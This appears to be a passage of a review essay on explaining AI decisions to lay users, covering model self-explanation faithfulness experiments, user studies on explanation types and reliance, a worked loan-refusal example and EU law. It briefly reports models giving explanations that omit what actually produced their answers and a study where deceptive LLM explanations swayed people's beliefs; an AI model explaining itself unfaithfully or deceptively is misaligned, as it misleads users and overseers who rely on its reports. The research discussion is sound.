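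| Model | Choices that differed when the explanation came after | Choices that differed when the explanation came first | Average change in score when the explanation came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% | −0.16 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% | −0.36 |

Scores ran from 1 to 4, and higher scores meant more support for the housing.

Some of these differences are noise, because the models generated each answer separately and with some randomness. An explanation given after a choice cannot have influenced it, though the instruction to explain might have. Phi-4's choices differed almost as often when it explained afterwards as when it explained first, and its changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so there is little evidence that explaining first changed its views. For Qwen and Gemma, the effect is much too large to be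 noise, and both became less supportive of the housing.

Asking these two models for a reason first affected their answers. If Gemma writes about traffic and then opposes a project, traffic may have affected that answer, but it does not explain why Gemma supports the same project when it answers directly. Asking for the reason afterwards does not change the answer, but an explanation given then played no part in producing it.

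### Where people and models differ

People and models can both give a convincing reason for a choice that had a different cause, and both are more accurate about obvious considerations. Fluency and confidence are poor signs of accuracy, since the faithful and unfaithful explanations in these experiments often looked much the same.

Researchers can test a model's explanations in ways they can't easily test a person's. They can give the same model the same question hundreds of times, with and without a hint, and estimate how the hint affected its answer to that question. They can't repeat the stocking experiment this way with one shopper, because the shopper would remember the earlier trials. Researchers can also alter a model's internal states and see how its answer and explanation change, which they can rarely do with people.

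Bortolotti thinks that people's explanations can shape their later behaviour, even if the explanations began as confabulations. If the director says that she values experience, her colleagues may hold her to it when she next hires someone, and she may come to value it more. But a model that gives a reason in one conversation is not bound by it in the next, unless the reason is stored somewhere that the model can read. It is also unclear whether a model's false explanation can be sincere, since that depends on whether models have beliefs.

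A false report about why someone made a choice can still contain a good reason for it. Bortolotti's example is Freya, who picks a nightgown because it is on the right but says she picked it because it is softer. It is in fact softer, so a friend who wants a soft nightgown can take her advice. Similarly, a model may choose an answer because of a hint and then write a valid proof of it. A reader can check the proof without knowing how the model chose the answer.

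But Freya's explanation would mislead a shopkeeper who wanted to know what she would buy next. He might order more soft nightgowns, when he only needed to move the expensive ones to the right.

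## Which explanations help lay users of an AI system?

An explanation can help a *lay user*, someone without technical training in how a system works, in at least four ways. It can satisfy her. It can help her predict what the system will do with new inputs, which researchers call *simulatability*. It can help her rely on the system when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. If the system has made a decision about her, it can help her contest the decision or get a different one next time. An explanation that does one of these things may not do the others, and satisfaction is by far the easiest to measure.

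### Feeling informed

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 things such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of these things worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. By the end, they rated their understanding lower than they had at the start. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for the plots of films, or for procedures such as cooking pasta.

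One cause may be that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, showed 329 students pictures of 41 devices and asked how well they understood how each one worked. Students who saw the devices whole rated their understanding 5.37 out of 7 on average, while those who saw the parts exposed rated it 4.22. Someone who uses a chatbot every day never sees its parts and could easily make the same mistake.

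If people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something, that does not prove their first rating was too high. According to *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who tried to explain how a zip works then said they knew less about how snow forms. Explaining may therefore make people more modest in general, without showing them particular gaps in what they know. To find out whether people understand something, researchers have to test them.

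Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested an explanation of a system that estimated how likely borrowers were to default. They asked 107 people to imagine being private lenders. Participants first studied 16 loan requests with the system's estimates, then saw a table that used red and blue shading to show how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.33 to 4.75 out of 7.

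Participants then answered eight questions about what the system would predict and got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Their confidence ratings hardly changed after the test, but fell to 3.64 when they saw their results, lower than before they had seen any explanation. Before that, they clearly felt better informed than they were, but we can't tell how much they had learned from the explanations because nobody took the test before seeing them.

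Chatbots may make this worse. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 students had to explain the answers to four questions. Some first asked a customised version of ChatGPT, which gave them prepared answers, and others received the same texts directly. The students who used the chatbot overestimated themselves most, and their explanations were less accurate than those of students who received the texts directly. One possible reason, suggested in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, is that people may think they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

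### Contrast, selection and conversation

Miller complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and urged them to learn from how people explain things to each other. He emphasised that everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning that people explain why one thing happened rather than another, and that people select one or two causes to mention. He also emphasised that explanations are social, because the explainer considers what the listener already believes and the listener can ask for more.

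Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies insects and spiders in pictures. When the user asks why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, it answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The user then asks why it didn't choose an octopus, which can also have eight legs. The program replies that its function is only to classify arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. The user wants different information each time, so the program explains its choice first by a feature of the picture and then by its own purpose.

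User studies support some of this advice better than the rest. People tend to like contrastive explanations, as they did in the alcohol app experiment described below. The value of selection is less clear, since people rated longer explanations of a self-driving car higher. Conversation has not yet shown much benefit either. Students who questioned a chatbot learned less than those who just read the text. However, the chatbot could not adapt its prepared answers to what the students knew, and Miller expects such adaptation to be the main advantage of conversation.

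Chromik and colleagues followed all three recommendations. Their table let users compare borrowers, left out facts that had changed an estimate by less than one percentage point, and let users enter an imaginary borrower to see what the system would predict. Users were still bad at predicting the system, though they might have done worse with a table that ignored the recommendations.

### "If" or "because"?

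*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) tested contrastive explanations with an invented app that used five facts, such as a person's weight and how much they had drunk, to judge whether they were over the alcohol limit for driving. Some participants read counterfactual explanations, such as that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more. Others read matching explanations with "because", such as that Zoe was under the limit because she had drunk little. After 16 such cases, both groups predicted the app's verdict on 16 new people.

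The 93 participants who saw these cases found the counterfactual explanations more helpful but did not predict better with them. Participants given either kind of explanation predicted about 66% of verdicts correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. Another 84 participants saw the same cases disguised as judgements about whether chemicals were safe, with unfamiliar technical terms. They also preferred counterfactuals and predicted no better with them, and their accuracy was only 56%. An earlier study by Greta Warren and colleagues found the same mismatch between what people liked and what helped them predict.

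Counterfactuals led to more accurate decisions overall in a second experiment, in which 173 other people imagined that the new cases were about themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. But this advantage appeared only when the action was safe. When it was unsafe, explanations with "because" worked better. In both situations, the more useful explanation mentioned the danger, either as what had happened or as what could have happened.

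An applicant rejected by a bank wants to know how to get a different answer, and she can learn that directly from a counterfactual. The participants were instead deciding whether to take a risk, so their results may not mean that a bank should explain a refusal with "because", even though a refusal is a bad outcome.

People who rated explanations of a self-driving car seemed to have the opposite preference, giving higher scores to answers about the car's purposes, or about what had influenced it, than to answers about what would have changed its behaviour. This result conflicts with Celar and Byrne's less than it seems to, because they did not test explanations about purposes, and their app has the same purpose in every case.

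The remaining conflict, over "if" and "because", might be due to the complexity of the system. The app considers five facts and gives one of two verdicts, so a user who learns that drinking less would have changed the verdict has learned a good part of the rule. The car does several things in a row, and a single change to the scene may explain only one of them. But neither study varied how complex the system was. The chemical version was unfamiliar, but no more complex than the alcohol version, because both used the same rule.

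The wording certainly differed. Celar and Byrne wrote their own explanations and made sure that each pair mentioned the same fact, whereas the prompt in the car study put counterfactuals at a disadvantage. The prompt would have done this however complex the system was, so wording is the safer explanation for now. Researchers could settle the question by writing matched explanations of all three kinds for a simple system and a complex one.

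### Guessing what a model will answer next

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether a language model's explanations of its own answers help people predict its other answers. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be whether all birds fly and the second whether some birds do. In a second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

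The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could well be chance with 700 questions in each phase. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth's claim that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy fits these human results poorly, and fits the language models that did the same task better. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions both answered, people and the language model made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, so language models are a poor substitute for human users in such tests.

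The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the new question. They had trouble when the new question changed a condition that the explanation did not mention. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct guess. In one case, GPT-4 had compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that it would call police work dangerous.

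An explanation that leaves out what produced an answer can still help people predict the model's other answers, provided that the model follows the stated rule in those cases. Current models may follow their stated rules more reliably than the ones Hong and Roth tested, which were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. The human results cover only GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and much more capable models have since replaced all three.

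### Accepting wrong answers

An explanation could help people notice that an answer is wrong, or it could persuade them to accept it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities with 308 American adults and hard factual questions. Participants saw answers from Theta, a fictitious language model that was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The table gives the percentage of participants who accepted the answer.

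| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Participants could not tell good explanations from bad ones by how convincing they seemed, rating the justification 5.52 out of 7 on average when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, even though participants clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. But these sources were real and relevant, and invented ones would presumably not have helped.

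In the first row, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot study, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. People might rely on explanations less when they know more about the subject.

Whether explanations do more good than harm depends partly on how often the system is right. If it is right 90% of the time and people react as they did to Theta, they would be right in 0.9 × 67.2% + 0.1 × 21.8% = 62.7% of cases with answers alone, 72.1% with explanations, 69.2% with sources and 74.2% with both. If the system is right only half the time, the figures are 44.5% with answers alone, 47.7% with explanations, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both. Compared with answers alone, explanations improve the average in both cases, although they also lead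 people to accept more wrong answers. A better average may not justify this if a wrong answer could poison someone.

Inconsistencies in an explanation can help users notice that an answer is wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants relied less on wrong answers with inconsistent explanations than on those with consistent explanations or none.

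People can also catch an error if they know something about the subject. Celar and Byrne tested versions of their app that gave the wrong verdict every time. Participants found the explanations less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals. This is because anyone can see that an empty stomach is not why someone is under the limit, but few people know what makes a chemical safe. The result fits the research reviewed in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, which suggests that explanations help mainly when they let users check whether the output is correct.

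Explanations can do more damage when somebody wants to mislead. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. A designer who measured only persuasiveness would have chosen the deceptive explanations.

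### A refused loan

Suppose that Nadia applies for a loan of €12,000 and the bank's AI system refuses it. The system consists of 100 decision trees, each of which uses the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about an applicant to predict whether she will repay. The bank refuses an applicant if more than 15 trees predict that she won't repay, and 24 predict this for Nadia. Ten of those 24 would predict the same for an ordinary applicant. The other 14 do so only because of the combination of a missed payment on her record and a loan that is large for her income.

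The bank could explain its refusal in four ways.

| Explanation | What Nadia can do with it | What makes it honest |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: the bank refused in order to avoid loans that people can't repay | Argue that she can repay, or that the refusal does not serve this purpose | The bank really uses the system for this, and not, for example, to steer people towards a more expensive loan |
| Factors: the missed payment and the size of the loan each added 7 points to her risk score | Check both facts and correct any mistake | The points come from the system that made the decision, and no other factor mattered much |
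| Mechanism: 24 of the 100 trees predicted that she would not repay, and the limit is 15 | Very little by herself, though an expert could use the details to audit the system | The description fits the version of the system that handled her application |
| Counterfactual: the bank would have approved a loan of €8,000 | Apply for €8,000 | The system approves her application if only the amount changes |

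The purpose in the first explanation is the bank's, so the explanation can be true even if the system, like a corkscrew, has no goals of its own. If the bank wrote instead that the system "wanted to protect" Nadia from debt, it would be claiming that the system had a desire, which the refusal does not show.

The points in the second explanation come from a common method called SHAP, which Chromik and colleagues also used. It divides the difference between an applicant's score and a baseline among the factors. Here the baseline is the ordinary applicant's score of 10:

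24 = 10 + 7 (missed payment) + 7 (size of loan)

SHAP calculates a factor's points by adding the factors in every possible order and averaging that factor's effect. The missed payment adds nothing if it comes first, because neither factor matters alone, and 14 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 7. The same calculation gives 7 for the size of the loan.

Dealing with either factor would bring Nadia's score down to 10. But she could easily misread these points and think that dealing with only one would leave her at 17, which is still too high, and that she therefore has to deal with both. The points correctly divide responsibility between the two factors, but Nadia wants to know what to change.

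A list of factors also doesn't explain why they matter. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) discusses a finding that the word "Chicago" in a review of a Chicago hotel is a sign that the review is fake. The likely reason is that fake reviews tend to emphasise brand names and places. Few readers would guess this from the word alone. If the bank's list included how long Nadia had lived at her address, she would have to guess what that had to do with repaying a loan.

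Nadia learns from the counterfactual explanation that she could apply for a smaller loan, but not that the bank would also have approved the original one if she had not missed a payment. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, she could get the full €12,000 by correcting the record. A letter that mentions only the smaller loan, though true, gives her no reason to check. The bank should therefore tell her both ways of getting approval and list the facts it used. It should also avoid promising that the smaller loan will be approved later, since it may change the system in the meantime.

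### What EU law requires

In the European Union, Nadia has legal rights to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, restricts decisions that significantly affect people and rely solely on automated processing. A bank may make such a decision if, for example, it is necessary for a contract or the applicant has explicitly consented. Nadia can then give her point of view, contest the decision, and demand that a human step in. She is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision of this kind if the lender relies heavily on the score.

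In February 2025, the court explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that people must receive an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that were actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation. The word "actually" rules out an explanation that sounds plausible but does not describe how the system reached its result.

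EU countries have had to apply a revised consumer credit directive since 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether someone can repay, that person can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment, and a review of the decision. A lender that refuses a loan on this basis must tell the applicant that the assessment was automated and how to contest it. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

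The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them. Most systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk. The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, for credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest. Anyone relying on the Act will need to check which date applies. Nadia needs the Act less, because her rights under the GDPR and the credit directive do not depend on that timetable. It matters more to people whose case was decided by a person with an AI system's help, since the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not cover them.

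### Reasons, uncertainty and follow-up questions

When a chatbot explains an answer, it usually gives grounds for thinking the answer is correct. Kim and colleagues point out that this differs from describing how the model arrived at it. Designers should distinguish the two. "I chose this because" is a claim about what produced the answer, and models' explanations often omit things that influenced the answer. A designer should use this wording only after testing that the answer changes when the stated reason does. For example, "the car stopped to let people cross" is a fair explanation if its designers built it to give way to pedestrians and it would have driven on if the crossing had been empty.

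Miller warned that probabilities make poor explanations. If the bank tells Nadia that 24% of similar applicants fail to repay, she will still want to know why. But users also need to know how reliable an answer is so they can decide how far to trust it. Kim and colleagues review several ways of showing uncertainty, such as highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer or using phrases that express doubt, and report that only some of them help people rely on a model appropriately. Their own results suggest directing people to something they can check, such as a source or a contradiction between two statements.

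An explanation should also make clear what is uncertain. The bank knows it refused Nadia and which limit it applied. It doesn't know whether she would have repaid the loan, and it may not be sure its list of factors is complete. A single confidence score would combine these, so she might think the bank was unsure about its decision when it was only unsure whether she would have repaid.

Designers can't expect people to ask for what an explanation leaves out. When Theta gave a right answer with no explanation or sources, 71.4% of participants said they would probably ask a follow-up question. With an explanation, only 28.2% did. The drop was almost as large for wrong answers, which people most needed to question, from 65.3% to 27.6%. An empty question box is therefore unlikely to be enough. The bank could offer Nadia specific questions, such as which facts it used, which of them she can correct,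 and what would have led to approval.

The answers also need to be reliable. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) imagine a clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. At first, the clinic gives patients 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of the protein troponin and 0.5 for being over 65, and subtracts 1 for a clear cause unrelated to the heart. Patients with at least 2 points see the specialist. A nurse can work out that a patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and that a raised troponin level would bring the patient's score to 2.5. The clinic later adds a chatbot. When a doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin level changed, it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

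Pafla and colleagues conclude that a system is explainable only if people can use it to check and correct what is going on, and that many chatbots fail this test. The example is invented, so it shows what could go wrong but not how often. Someone could also answer the doctor's question without fixed points for each factor, by running the system again with a different troponin level, several times if its answers vary. This is more trustworthy than asking a chatbot what it would have said, because the chatbot's reply is only a prediction about itself. With fixed points, though, the nurse can work out the next patient's result without running anything.

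The bank could let Nadia rerun her own application in the same way. She could enter €8,000 and see that the system approves it, then try €12,000 without the missed payment. The bank could ask her to guess each result before it appears. Chromik and colleagues found that people rated their own understanding lower after seeing how many of their predictions were wrong. If Nadia has misunderstood the system, she would do better to find out before she applies again.
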